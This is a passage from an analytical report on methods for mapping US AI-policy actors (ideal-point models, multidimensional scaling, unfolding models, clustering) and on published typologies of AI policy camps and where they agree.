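| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Type A actors want few duties and one national rule. Type B actors want safety duties and want states to stay free to impose them. Type C actors want a strict national law in place of state laws, and type D actors want neither duties nor federal override of state laws.

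The scores on each question average zero, so the total variation is the sum of all the squared scores, which is 24. A straight line through A and B explains 20/24 of the variance, or 83%, because each of those ten actors is 1.41 (the square root of 2) from the center, and their squared distances of 2 add up to 20.

An analyst who saw only that percentage would probably settle for one dimension and miss that C and D, which disagree on everything, land on the same central point. The true distance between them is 2.83, the same as between A and B, but on the line it is zero. C shares one answer with A and one with B, so it is 2 from each, but the line shrinks both distances to 1.41.

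The percentage is high because ten of the twelve actors belong to A or B. With three actors of each type, any line through the center would explain exactly half the variance. A high percentage therefore shows that most actors take part in the main dispute, but the map may still place some actors badly. That is a serious weakness when looking for bridging actors, who are likely to be few and off the main line.

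Real voting records contain pairs like C and D. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, picks 20 votes a year and rates members of Congress by how often they took its side. In 2005 it gave two House Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, the same rating of 15%. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) point out in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* that each took the liberal side three times, but never on the same vote. When Diaconis and colleagues ranked 401 members using all that year's votes, Bono came 248th and Gutknecht 373rd.

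### Estimating ideal points from votes

The standard method treats each vote as a choice between two points on the map: the proposal, and whatever will happen if the proposal fails. An actor tends to choose the nearer point, with some random error. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive this model:

P(actor i supports item j) = Φ(β_j · x_i − α_j)

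- x_i is the actor's ideal point, which is one number on a one-dimensional map and two numbers on a two-dimensional map.
- β_j is the item's direction, with one number for each dimension. A number far from zero means that support depends heavily on an actor's place along that dimension. Zero means that the dimension is irrelevant to the item.
- The dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add the results".
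- α_j sets how far an actor must lean in the item's direction before support becomes as likely as opposition.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%.

The formula follows from the squared distances between an actor and the two options. If the proposal is at p and the alternative at q on a one-dimensional map, the proposal's advantage for an actor at x is (x − q)² − (x − p)². The x² terms cancel, which leaves 2(p − q)x − (p² − q²). Dividing by σ, the typical size of the random error, gives β = 2(p − q)/σ and α = (p² − q²)/σ.

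Suppose, as an invented example, that a scale measures outside checks on developers, where 0 means no checks, 1 means a yearly audit and 2 means a government license. A bill would move the law from 0 to 1, and σ is 1, so β is 2 and α is 1. An actor at 0 has a 16% chance of supporting the bill, an actor at 0.5 has a 50% chance, and an actor at 1 has an 84% chance. An actor at 2, who wants licensing, has a 99.9% chance. Under this model, anyone who wants more than the bill offers is almost certain to support it, which is often false.

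The analyst knows only the votes and has to estimate everything else. Knowing either the items' directions or the actors' ideal points would let the analyst estimate the other with ordinary regression. Clinton and colleagues alternate between estimating the directions and the ideal points many times, drawing random values at each step, until the draws settle into a stable pattern. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each actor's position is.

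With a single dimension, this method correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the 1999–2000 House. It also placed a member who resigned after 19 votes, whom the older NOMINATE method left out. It can use any vote that isn't unanimous, even the Senate's 99–1 vote on the freeze of state AI laws, though that vote would hardly change any senator's estimated position.

### Why a two-dimensional map needs its rotation fixed

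An analyst can't determine the map's orientation from the votes, because an actor's position enters the formula only through the product β_j · x_i. Take an actor at (1, 1) and an item with direction (1, 0), whose product is 1. If the analyst rotates the whole map 90° counterclockwise, the actor moves to (−1, 1) and the item's direction becomes (0, 1), but the product is still 1. Rotating the map by any angle leaves every such product, and therefore every predicted vote, unchanged. The analyst therefore can't establish from votes alone, however many there are, that the horizontal axis stands for safety duties.

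Votes don't determine the relative lengths of the axes either. If the analyst doubles every position along one axis and halves the component of each item's direction along that axis, the predictions again stay the same. This is worse than the rotation problem for judging which actors are close, because stretching the map changes the distances between them and rotating it doesn't.

The analyst has to settle these matters by assumption. A map with d dimensions needs d(d + 1) restrictions, as Clinton and colleagues explain. A one-dimensional map needs two, and they suggest setting the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. A two-dimensional map needs six, which the analyst can supply by fixing both coordinates of three actors. But on a map of a few dozen actors in AI policy, three fixed positions would be a large part of the result, and the analyst could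 not report them as findings.

Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, prefers to fix items instead. After an analyst has chosen a pair of axes, the map still has eight equivalent versions, because either axis can flip and the two can swap places. If the analyst assumes that support for one chosen item rises along the horizontal axis and doesn't depend on the vertical one, two versions remain, which differ only in which end of the vertical axis is up. A second chosen item can decide between them.

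For frontier AI, one question should measure only support for duties on developers, and another only support for federal override of state laws. Asking about SB 53 would be a poor way to measure support for duties, because an actor that wanted Congress to impose the same duties might refuse to endorse a state law. It would be better to ask whether developers should have to publish safety plans, no matter who requires it.

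Potthoff (2018), in *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data*, objects that such assumptions are arbitrary with two or more dimensions but still affect the results. Potthoff recommends exploring principal components analysis, which finds the lines along which actors vary most, such as the A–B line in the example. This method needs no assumptions about how actors vote, but its axes depend on which actors are in the data. With any method, it helps to redraw the map under two or three sets of assumptions and trust only the groupings that appear every time.

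### Starting from distances between actors

In multidimensional scaling (MDS), the analyst measures how far apart each pair of actors is and then looks for an arrangement of points with the same distances. This requires no theory of voting. Diaconis and colleagues set out the three steps of the classical version.

1. Square all the distances. From each one, subtract its row average and its column average and add back the overall average. Multiply the results by −½. The new table records how each actor's position relates to every other's, measured from the center of the map.
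2. Break this table into its independent patterns, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for.
3. Keep the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, one for each dimension of the map, and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the actors' coordinates.

For the twelve invented actors, this method gives two eigenvalues above zero, 20 and 4, which sum to the total variation of 24. The horizontal axis of the new map runs from A to B and the vertical axis from D to C. All the distances are correct, but the analyst must rotate the map by 45 degrees before each axis matches one of the original questions.

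The distance between two actors on the map can be the square root of the share of questions on which they disagree, because with yes-or-no answers, straight-line distance grows with the square root of the number of disagreements. The share itself is a natural measure, but no flat map can reproduce it in the example. A and B would be 1 apart and C would be 0.5 from each, which puts C exactly halfway between them. D would have to be at the same point, yet C and D disagree on everything and should be 1 apart.

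MDS is more flexible than the voting model because it can start from any reasonable measure of distance, including one that gives partial credit when an actor supports a bill only if amended. But MDS uses only the distances, so the analyst has to go back to the original answers to find out what an axis means, whereas the voting model estimates which items separate actors along each axis. MDS also gives no margin of error by itself.

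### How many dimensions to use

The eigenvalues are a useful place to start. When Diaconis and colleagues applied MDS to the House votes of 2005, the three largest were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The first is about 17 times the second, so the division between the parties dominated that House. But the positions of the twelve actors show that a dominant first dimension can leave out the cases that matter most.

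Another check is to count how many more answers the map predicts correctly with an extra dimension. The twelve actors gave 24 answers, and guessing the same answer for everyone on each question gets 12 right. A map with only the A–B line gets 22 right. It correctly predicts the answers of all ten actors in A and B, but it has to predict the same answers for C and D, so it gets one of them wrong on each question. Adding the second dimension raises the score to 24. The percentage gain is small, but both corrected answers come from C and D, so an analyst should look at whose answers improve as well as how many.

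Adding dimensions always improves the fit to answers the analyst has already used. A fairer test is to hide some answers, estimate the map without them and then predict them. Suppose the analyst hides C's answer on federal override. Ten of the other eleven actors gave opposite answers on duties and override, so a one-dimensional map would wrongly predict that C, who supports duties, opposes override. But a two-dimensional map couldn't predict the answer at all, because no other question in the data concerns override. The test works only when several questions concern each dimension, so a coder who suspects that override is a separate dimension should record positions on at least three or four federal override proposals.

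Jackman checks for a second dimension by looking for votes that don't clearly separate senators along the first. In a one-dimensional map of the Senate of 1997 and 1998, 446 of the 486 votes did separate them. Only 40 votes were left in which to look for another dimension, and most of those were too lopsided to contain much information. Jackman warns that when one dimension fits this well, the data may be too weak to locate anyone on a second.

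Frontier AI has the opposite problem. Positions may well vary along two dimensions, but there is too little evidence to estimate them. A two-dimensional map of the Senate from that period has 1,802 unknowns, but 100 senators casting 534 votes each provide about 30 votes per unknown. The earlier table covers six developers' positions on three state bills and the EU code, and only 14 of its 24 cells contain a position that the company itself took. A two-dimensional map of those companies would have 18 unknowns even after the analyst fixed three companies in place, so many different maps would fit the 14 positions perfectly. A one-dimensional map would be barely better, with 12 unknowns.

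The distance between some pairs of actors is unknown because they have no recorded positions on the same question. For example, Microsoft's only entry is on the EU code, and the only entry for the investor Andreessen Horowitz is a partner's speech against SB 1047. Assigning them an average distance would treat them as moderately close without any evidence that they are.

Actors that rarely vote can also look like moderates. Jackman's method starts by assuming that actors' positions follow a bell curve around the center, then adjusts each position using the actor's votes. An actor with hardly any votes stays near the center, where an analyst might mistake it for a bridge between the camps. Its estimated position would have a very wide margin of error, so a map that shows only the points is misleading.

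Some important actors have a firm position on one dimension and none on the other. The White House and the super PAC network Leading the Future both support federal override, but their positions on binding federal duties are open. On a map of the two questions, each should appear as a line across all possible positions on duties, not as a point in the middle.

### When opposites vote alike

Suppose Congress votes on a single bill that would both impose safety duties and override state laws. A rejects it because of the duties, and B because of the override. Critics of the Great American AI Act had opposite complaints of this kind. C supports the bill, and D opposes both halves.

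A standard model doesn't account for the reasons behind votes, so it places actors who vote the same way closer together on the map. If the only recorded votes were on package bills like this one, it would place A and B at the same point even though they disagree on both questions. Separate votes on duties and on override would distinguish them, but American legislators rarely get to vote on the parts of a package separately.

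*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) studied the same problem in one dimension. From 2019 to 2021, the Squad, a group of four left-wing House Democrats that included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, often voted against their party's bills because the bills didn't go far enough. Republicans voted against the same bills for going too far. For example, Republicans objected that an early 2019 bill to prevent a government shutdown had no money for a border wall, while left-wing Democrats objected that it still spent too much on detaining migrants. NOMINATE counted such votes as agreement with Republicans and placed Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative Democrats in the House.

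The standard model makes this mistake because its predicted support can only rise or fall steadily along the line. An unfolding model lets support rise to a peak and then decline. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery adapted one from psychology with four underlying responses, since an actor can agree or disagree with a proposal from either below or above it. The voting record shows only yes or no, so the model adds together the probabilities of the two kinds of "yes", and does the same for "no". It estimates the "bliss point" at which support is highest, and uses only one more number per item than the standard model.

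*A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodríguez, 2024) connects this more directly to the idea of choosing the nearest point. It gives each bill one "yes" position with a "no" position on either side. One "no" means keeping the present law, and the other means holding out for something stronger. If the second "no" position is extremely far away, nobody chooses it, and the model becomes the standard one.

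In the invented audit bill example, the present law is at 0, the bill is at 1, and licensing, the stronger option, is at 2. In the logistic version of their model, the chance of a yes vote peaks at 58% for an actor at 1 and falls to 27% for an actor at 0 or 2. The standard model gave the supporter of licensing a 99.9% chance of voting yes. How that actor would actually vote depends on whether they would accept an audit law as a first step or reject it as a substitute for licensing.

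Congressional data support the unfolding model. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery analyzed 846 votes by 438 House members, and their model put the four members of the Squad at the liberal end of the House. They estimated that nearly 17% of the roll calls had the rise-and-fall shape, and that the share in other recent Congresses ranged from about a tenth to a third. In simulated data without any such votes, their results had a correlation of 0.999 with the standard model's, so the extra flexibility did little harm. Lei and Rodríguez found that their version fitted House votes from 1987 to 2022 better than the standard model, after a penalty for its greater complexity.

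Surveys can have the same problem. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked more than 2,600 people about immigration, and people on both sides could disagree with some of the statements, such as one saying that the current level of enforcement is fine. A standard model treated answers to these statements as almost worthless, while the unfolding model could use them. A survey of legislators should avoid asking whether they are satisfied with current AI rules, because a "no" could come from either side.

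These unfolding models work along one line, so they don't fully solve the problem of package bills. On the A–B line, support for the bill in the example would peak in the middle, and the model would correctly predict that A and B reject it. But C and D share the central point, so the model would have to give them the same chance of supporting the bill. Separating C from D requires a second dimension. A second dimension doesn't help in every case, though. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) report that adding dimensions to a standard model often leaves the fit poor and makes the results harder to interpret.

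Researchers who code AI positions have an advantage over those who analyze roll calls, because letters and statements usually give reasons. They can code each part of a package separately and record whether an actor that rejected a duty found it too strict or too weak. Support for each of those claims should rise steadily in one direction along the line, so the standard model can handle them. Unfolding models are most useful when the vote is the only record.

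### The horseshoe artifact

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) can produce a second dimension that doesn't exist. Diaconis and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of 401 House members as the share of 669 votes in 2005 on which the two disagreed. Because they trusted small distances more than large ones, they compressed the large ones with the formula 1 − e^(−d), where d is the original distance. Their three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

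They then proved that a simple ordering is enough to create the shape. If members stand at equal intervals along a straight line and the analyst compresses the large distances in this way, MDS bends the line into a curve. The first coordinate runs from one end of the line to the other, and the second separates the middle from both ends. The second coordinate contains no information beyond the members' order, even though it looks like a new subject of disagreement. Two parties far apart, each with its own internal order, produce two horseshoes.

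A distance measure with an upper limit can make positions on a single line appear to need a second dimension. Suppose three hypothetical actors are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the measure can't exceed 1.5. The recorded distances are 1 between neighbors and 1.5, instead of 2, between the two ends. Those distances don't fit on a straight line, so the map has to be a triangle, with the middle actor off to one side.

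Maps of AI positions understate the largest distances between actors because they rest on few questions. Once two actors disagree on all seven questions, the map can't place them any further apart, however extreme one of them becomes.

Analysts could also mistake the artifact for a real alliance of left and right populists against AI companies, because either would put the two ends of the line on the same side of the second axis, away from the middle. They can tell the two apart by looking for specific questions on which both ends gave the same answer and the middle gave a different one. The testing bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored together is the kind of evidence to look for.

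The arrangement of the points also helps identify a horseshoe, in which everyone in the middle of the first axis is at the same end of the second. The twelve-actor example is not a horseshoe, because C and D are both in the middle of the first axis but at opposite ends of the second.

### Combining several sets of estimates

Votes, donations and statements can each yield a map, and the maps often differ. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) compares three kinds of scores for House candidates, based on their votes (NOMINATE), their donors and the wording of their campaign websites. All three separate Democrats from Republicans well, but they are much less correlated within each party. Among Democrats, the correlation between the vote and donation scores was 0.017. Researchers who substitute one score for another are therefore relying mostly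 on the difference between the parties.

Meisels and colleagues propose consensus multidimensional scaling, which measures the distances between candidates separately within each source and then searches for the single map that best fits them all. The method can stretch or shrink the map's axes to suit each source's scale. If a source lacks either candidate in a pair, the method skips that pair for that source instead of estimating the distance. It also gives every source equal weight, whereas principal components analysis gives more influence to a source with more dimensions.

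The method's first check, relative error, is the share of the total mismatch that comes from each source. With three sources, a share far above a third means that source disagrees with the others. The second, the leave-one-out check, drops a source, redraws the map and measures how much the map has changed. Neither check shows which source is right, and the one that disagrees may be the most accurate.

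The consensus scores changed some conclusions when applied to 5,389 entries for candidates from 2016 to 2024. More liberal Democrats appeared to attract more donors under these scores, whereas donation scores had suggested that more moderate Democrats did. Part of the problem with the donation scores is that they use donations to explain donations, which is circular.

Similarly, an analyst who maps legislators partly by which AI super PAC backed them can't then use the map to test whether these super PACs back their allies. It would be safer to build the map from bills and statements, then compare it with the spending.

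Consensus scaling would be hard to apply to frontier AI today because Congress, one of the sources it would draw on, has held hardly any informative votes. It also can't remove an error that several sources share. If most of them mainly measure party, so will the consensus, and a Republican who supports strict testing could be placed near Republicans who oppose it.

### Scoring documents by their text

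Computers can score far more documents than people can read. Meisels and colleagues used website scores from a program called wordfish, which places candidates on a single line based on how often they use particular words. This works best when opponents use different vocabularies. In AI policy, opponents often use the same vocabulary, since a company can write "catastrophic risk" many times in a letter that opposes a safety bill.

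*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policy documents on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The method combines computer analysis of the text with a scoring guide for each subject, written with experts in that subject. Using five scores avoids forcing every proposal onto a single scale from "for regulation" to "against".

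The scores measure how much a document emphasizes each subject, and emphasis is different from support. A bill that created strict safety duties and a bill that abolished them could both score high on safety. OpenAI's letter of August 2024 dwelt on frontier risks while opposing SB 1047. The scores can help a coder find the documents that discuss a question, but someone still has to work out which side each one takes.

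Carvão and colleagues also tested commercial language models, which many policy analysts already use to interpret and score AI bills. The results varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. They conclude that commercial models obscure trade-offs that the team's own instrument reveals. But their benchmark was a model they had trained themselves, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the commercial model was wrong.

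Their test covers single documents. Placing actors is harder, because a coder has to weigh several documents by the same actor and leave a cell blank when there is too little evidence. A language model might do both well, but a good score on single documents wouldn't prove it.

A direct test of the language model's coding would start with two people separately coding the same few hundred entries from the same documents. Their rate of disagreement is the standard for the model to meet. The model should then code those entries several times, with differently worded prompts, and a second model should repeat the work. If the answers change with the wording, averaging them may make the result more stable but won't correct an error that all the runs share.

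Two further checks address mistakes that a language model is especially likely to make. The first is to remove the actors' names from the documents. If the codes then change, the model was probably relying on what it already knew of the actors' reputations, and a map built from its codes would repeat old assumptions about who belongs with whom. The second is to include actors who have taken no position on a question and see whether the model fills those cells with plausible guesses. If it does, the table and map will look complete, but much of the evidence will be made up.

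## Grouping the actors into camps

A map shows how far apart actors are, but someone still has to decide where to divide them into camps. An algorithm can group them using their coded positions, but most published lists of AI camps are based on an author's own knowledge of the people involved. The same checks apply to both methods.

### Clustering

A clustering method sorts actors into groups whose members are closer to each other than to outsiders. The most common is k-means, where the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The computer picks k starting points on the map and assigns each actor to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average position of its actors and repeats both steps until no actor changes group. The aim is to minimize the squared distances between actors and the centers of their groups.

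Of the twelve invented actors in the earlier example, five of type A oppose safety duties and support federal override of state laws, five of type B hold the opposite views, C supports both and D opposes both. The squared distances add up to 24 with one group, 6.7 with two, 3.3 with three and zero with four. Analysts often look for the "elbow", the point after which extra groups bring little improvement, which here is at two groups.

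But two divisions of the actors give 6.7. One groups A with D and B with C, based on their views of safety duties. The other groups A with C and B with D, based on their views of federal override. The program may return either, depending on its random starting points, so an analyst who ran it only once would be assigning C and D to camps by chance.

Four groups fit perfectly but leave C and D each alone in a camp. The number of camps to use depends partly on what the list is for. Someone counting likely votes for a bill may prefer two large groups, while someone looking for intermediaries needs to see C and D separately.

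K-means also needs an answer in every cell of the table. Hierarchical clustering works better when answers are missing, because it can measure how often two actors disagree on the questions they have both answered. It merges the closest pair, then the next closest, and produces a tree that the analyst can cut into as many groups as needed. But the records on frontier rules are too thin for an algorithm to produce trustworthy camps, so the camps described below are based on judgment.

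### Three checks

To test whether the camps are stable, the analyst removes one actor or one question at a time, sorts the actors again and sees who moves. Without the override question, C joins B and D joins A, while without the duties question, C joins A and D joins B. The A and B actors never move. An actor whose camp depends on a single question should stay unassigned. Rerunning the program from new random starting points is a weaker check because it doesn't change the evidence.

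An actor's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the actor is well inside its group, and a score near 0 means that it is on the border. When the twelve actors are split by their view of duties, those of types A and B score 0.85, while those of types C and D score 0.06. The average is 0.72 despite the low scores for C and D, so analysts should publish each actor's score as well.

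An analyst can test the camps by predicting how each will respond to a new bill before anyone has reacted, then comparing the predictions with the first public statements. The camps are useful only if predictions based on them are more accurate than predictions based on party or type of organization. If the analyst drew up the camps after the 2025 fight over the freeze on state AI laws, the fact that they fit that fight is not evidence for them.

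### Published typologies

No public resource yet shows where the main actors stand on the critical questions, according to *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project trying to build one. The existing typologies are mostly informed essays.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described two camps that both wanted regulation but spent much of their energy attacking each other. "Doomers" feared catastrophe from future systems, and "ethicists" wanted action on present harms such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, instead divided everyone into regulation "optimists" and "skeptics". They counted both Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group, as skeptics because both had warned the British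 Parliament that big AI companies might capture their regulators. This one shared concern is weak evidence that the two belong in the same camp, since they had rarely agreed on technology policy before.

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, counts a group as a tribe only if its members share beliefs, camaraderie and infrastructure such as events or funders. That makes a tribe something between a camp and a coalition. The guide leaves out China hawks because nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and uses the goal to justify contradictory policies. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, sorts political elites into four quadrants by party and attitude to AI, and stresses that the quadrants do not describe voters. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, lists six factions.

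| Typology | Groups | Method | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Toner, 2024 | Doomers; ethicists | Policy research and conversations with advocates | Georgetown researchers who wanted the two camps to cooperate |
| Mehlman and Perault, 2024 | Regulation optimists; regulation skeptics | Examples of new alliances | Both consult on technology policy |
| Justen | AI safety; ethics and bias; Tech Right; MAGA base | History of each community and its institutions | Works at a journalism center funded by Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety |
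| Saunders, 2026 | Pro-AI and anti-AI wings of each party | Judgment, with a sketched map | Political scientist who has long argued that voters help drive party realignments |
| Gage, November 2026 | Tech Right; AI Safety; AI Ethics; AI Populists; MAGA Populists; Pragmatists | Campaign filings and news reports, with regular updates | Open |

Some actors fit these lists badly. Saunders places Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, beside the Chamber of Progress, but Bores wrote the RAISE Act and the Chamber of Progress mocked SB 1047. Elon Musk, who endorsed SB 1047, is in the same quadrant as David Sacks. None of the four quadrants includes Anthropic, which builds frontier models and wants binding rules for them, and so has no natural place on a scale from pro-AI to anti-AI.

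Alliance for a Better Future is harder to place. Gage describes it as a pro-AI group allied with the Tech Right and reports that it spent money on three Republican Senate candidates. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls it a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers, who compared unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Anyone classifying it should find its positions on specific bills before putting it in either camp.

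The choice of which actors to study can also leave out a whole camp. *AI discourse analyzed* started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts, followed their connections and used AI to sort roughly 740 accounts into five groups. Two groups worry about catastrophe, one favors rapid scaling, one favors open-source models and one doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI. None of the groups is populist. The search began among AI insiders and excluded organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, so populists such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had little chance of appearing.

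### Five camps and their internal splits

The five camps below draw on all these lists. They leave out Gage's Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills, because helping to draft a bill doesn't show which duties someone wants.

The light-touch camp wants few duties on developers and one national rule. It includes a16z, Sacks, the super PAC network Leading the Future and most technology trade groups. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates effective accelerationists, who expect rapid AI development to bring medical advances and higher living standards, from a more nationalist tech right that wants to stay ahead of China. The camp also has a Democratic minority. The Chamber of Progress recently published a 65-page argument that Democrats had lost voters by attacking technology companies. Saunders notes that the Republican wing coordinates through donors, a popular podcast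 and direct access to the White House, and that the Democrats have nothing comparable.

The frontier-safety camp wants binding rules against catastrophic risk. It includes Anthropic, the Public First network and the advocacy groups that sponsored California's SB 53. Its members disagree about Anthropic. Justen reports that people close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, tend to see the company as a hypocrite. Those close to Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risks since 2016, often see Anthropic as the cautious developer that can set standards for the rest. The two groups also disagree about a pause or ban. Leicht complains in *The Flood* that a handful of advocacy organizations with similar tactics dominate the camp's work in Washington.

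The present-harms camp worries most about discrimination, surveillance and damage to workers and children. It includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the AI Now Institute and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Justen describes how researchers on algorithmic bias have merged into a broader left-leaning movement that objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Some members want better audits and ways for injured people to seek redress, while others would rather not have the products at all.

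Left populists care most about who controls AI. They include Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, some unions and the campaign groups Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Saunders distinguishes antitrust lawyers, such as the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, from Sanders and the unions, whose main concern is lost jobs. An earlier version of Gage's guide describes another split, over whether to campaign for a moratorium on data centers. Supporters think slowing construction will create room for wider rules, but some allies think AI regulation should not be tied to that campaign.

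Right populists share the distrust of AI companies but add concerns about family and religion. Bannon, Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene are prominent members. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon asks whether "the tech bros" or the American people will run the country. The American Conservative also counts the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox among the right's AI skeptics, though it calls them more "establishment". The two governors belong at the edge of this camp, since most of their proposals concern chatbots, children and data centers.

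The table shows each camp's position on the seven recurring questions in the debate. "Open" means there is too little evidence for an entry.

| Question | Light-touch | Frontier-safety | Present-harms | Left populists | Right populists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety plans and incident reports | Split | Support | Support | Open | Open |
| Compulsory outside audits | Mostly oppose | Support | Support | Open | Open |
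| Government power to block a release | Oppose | Support tests; veto open | Open | Open | Hawley supports; others open |
| Federal ceiling on state laws | Support | Mostly oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Mostly oppose |
| New liability for developers | Oppose | Support | Support | Open | Hawley supports; others open |
| Pause or ban | Oppose | Split | Open | Sanders supports a ban; others open | Open |
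| Joining frontier rules to children, jobs or data centers | Open | Open | Open | Split | Open |

Eight of the populists' fourteen entries are open, and three more are based on one senator's record. There is little evidence of which duties populists would put on frontier developers, although much of the public discussion treats them as a powerful bloc in favor of regulation. The present-harms entries need care too, because that camp has mostly asked for disclosure and audits of AI in general, not of frontier models.

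### Which camps agree on what

The frontier-safety and present-harms camps agree on the most questions: disclosure, outside audits and liability. Arnold and Toner identified these in 2024, along with more technical expertise in government, better methods of measuring AI risks and a public system for tracking incidents. They suggested that federal agencies could require an auditor's certificate for some of the AI they buy. According to Gage, "safety" means extinction risk to the frontier-safety camp and bias and discrimination to the present-harms camp, so both could support the same audit requirement in a bill but expect auditors to test for different things.

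The other four camps mostly oppose the light-touch camp on state laws. Justen lists Bannon, Greene, Hawley and the Republican senator Rand Paul as opponents of the 2025 freeze, alongside Sanders and Warren. They needed to agree only that Congress should not stop the states, whereas passing a federal law would require them to agree on its contents.

Left and right populists agree most visibly on data centers. Gage records that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states in November 2026. Almost 20 of them were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage calls this a "populist horseshoe". The results are good evidence that data centers are unpopular where people voted on them, but opponents probably organized measures where they expected to win. The results also don't show how Republicans and Democrats voted.

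The populists' reasons overlap only partly. Blaze Media lists water, electricity and jobs as the main material grievances on the right. On the left, the moratorium is also a way to put pressure on AI companies. Neither set of reasons implies a position on safety plans or audits, and a county that refuses a data center does not impose any duty on the company that would have trained a model there.

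Shared enemies can make two camps look closer than they are. Saunders observes that Hawley and Khan use similar language about corporate power, but Khan targeted mergers while Hawley has worked on legal immunity for online platforms and a ban on TikTok. Progressives and libertarians have a more specific overlap on surveillance, where they have long been allies. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance. Their agreement would not extend to duties on developers, which libertarians tend to resist.

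### Does the type of organization predict its position?

If companies always took one side and nonprofits the other, analysts could group them by type without coding their beliefs. Testing whether beliefs predict positions requires measuring the two separately. An analyst who infers both from the same letter will find that beliefs predict positions very well, because they are partly the same data.

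The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI regulation drew 1,216 responses, including 505 from identifiable organizations in the EU, about 40% of them businesses. Respondents rated the importance of six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Type of organization | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
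|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) | 4.60 | 4.72 |

These are statistical estimates of each group's average. Businesses wanted less regulation than the other groups, but on legal requirements they were only about half a point below NGOs. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses. The estimate for businesses varied a little by location, from 4.4 in countries with the weakest AI industries to 4.1 in those with the strongest. The NGOs were so close to the top of the scale that the survey could hardly separate strict ones from very strict ones. A company also risks much less by calling a requirement important than by supporting a specific bill.

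In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) examined position papers from the same consultation. Lake removed papers that were too short or not in English, leaving 326 of 440. A program searched each sentence for words linked to themes such as fundamental rights or certification, and k-means clustering then grouped the organizations by how much they emphasized each theme. The six groups centered on rights, industry concerns, technical governance, medical safety, innovation and a mixture of themes.

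Lake concludes that beliefs cut across types of organization. NGOs supplied 43.5% of the papers in the rights group, and businesses and academic institutions supplied about 14.5% each. But companies and business associations made up roughly 70% of the industry group, so the type of organization clearly mattered there.

The thesis shows what organizations wrote about more reliably than what they wanted. For example, the program put a call to inform citizens of the benefits of facial recognition under "biometric surveillance", a category that could also include objections to the technology. The medical group may simply be organizations that work in medicine. That would explain why Lake finds less division by type of organization than the questionnaire shows.

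The thesis also passes the three checks only in part. Silhouette scores were best with fewer than six groups, and five groups gave nearly the same picture as six. The groups held up with new random starting points, but Lake reports no test that removed actors or themes. The main text also gives the average share of sentences that matched a theme as about 9%, while the appendix implies about half in a typical paper, and this discrepancy is unexplained. Relying heavily on the exact groups would be unwise until someone repeats the analysis.

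The White House received 10,068 comments in 2025 on its planned AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had a language model assign each comment up to two of six worldviews: accelerationist, responsible AI, open AI, safety, public interest and national security. The final data covered 16 large technology companies, 249 smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 others, whom the researchers called civil society. They discarded the remaining 485 comments as vague or off-topic.

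The researchers found that their six worldviews worked well, but the model could only choose from those six labels, so this doesn't show that six camps exist. In an early trial, two language models gave the same worldview label in about 85% of cases, but both could have made the same mistakes.

"Civil society" was also a very mixed category, which included JPMorgan Chase, trade associations and private individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, analyzed the same comments in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It found that individuals sent about 93% of them, and that about 95% of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright. Only 721 comments came from organizations. Comparing industry with civil society in the full data therefore mostly means comparing companies with people worried about copyright.

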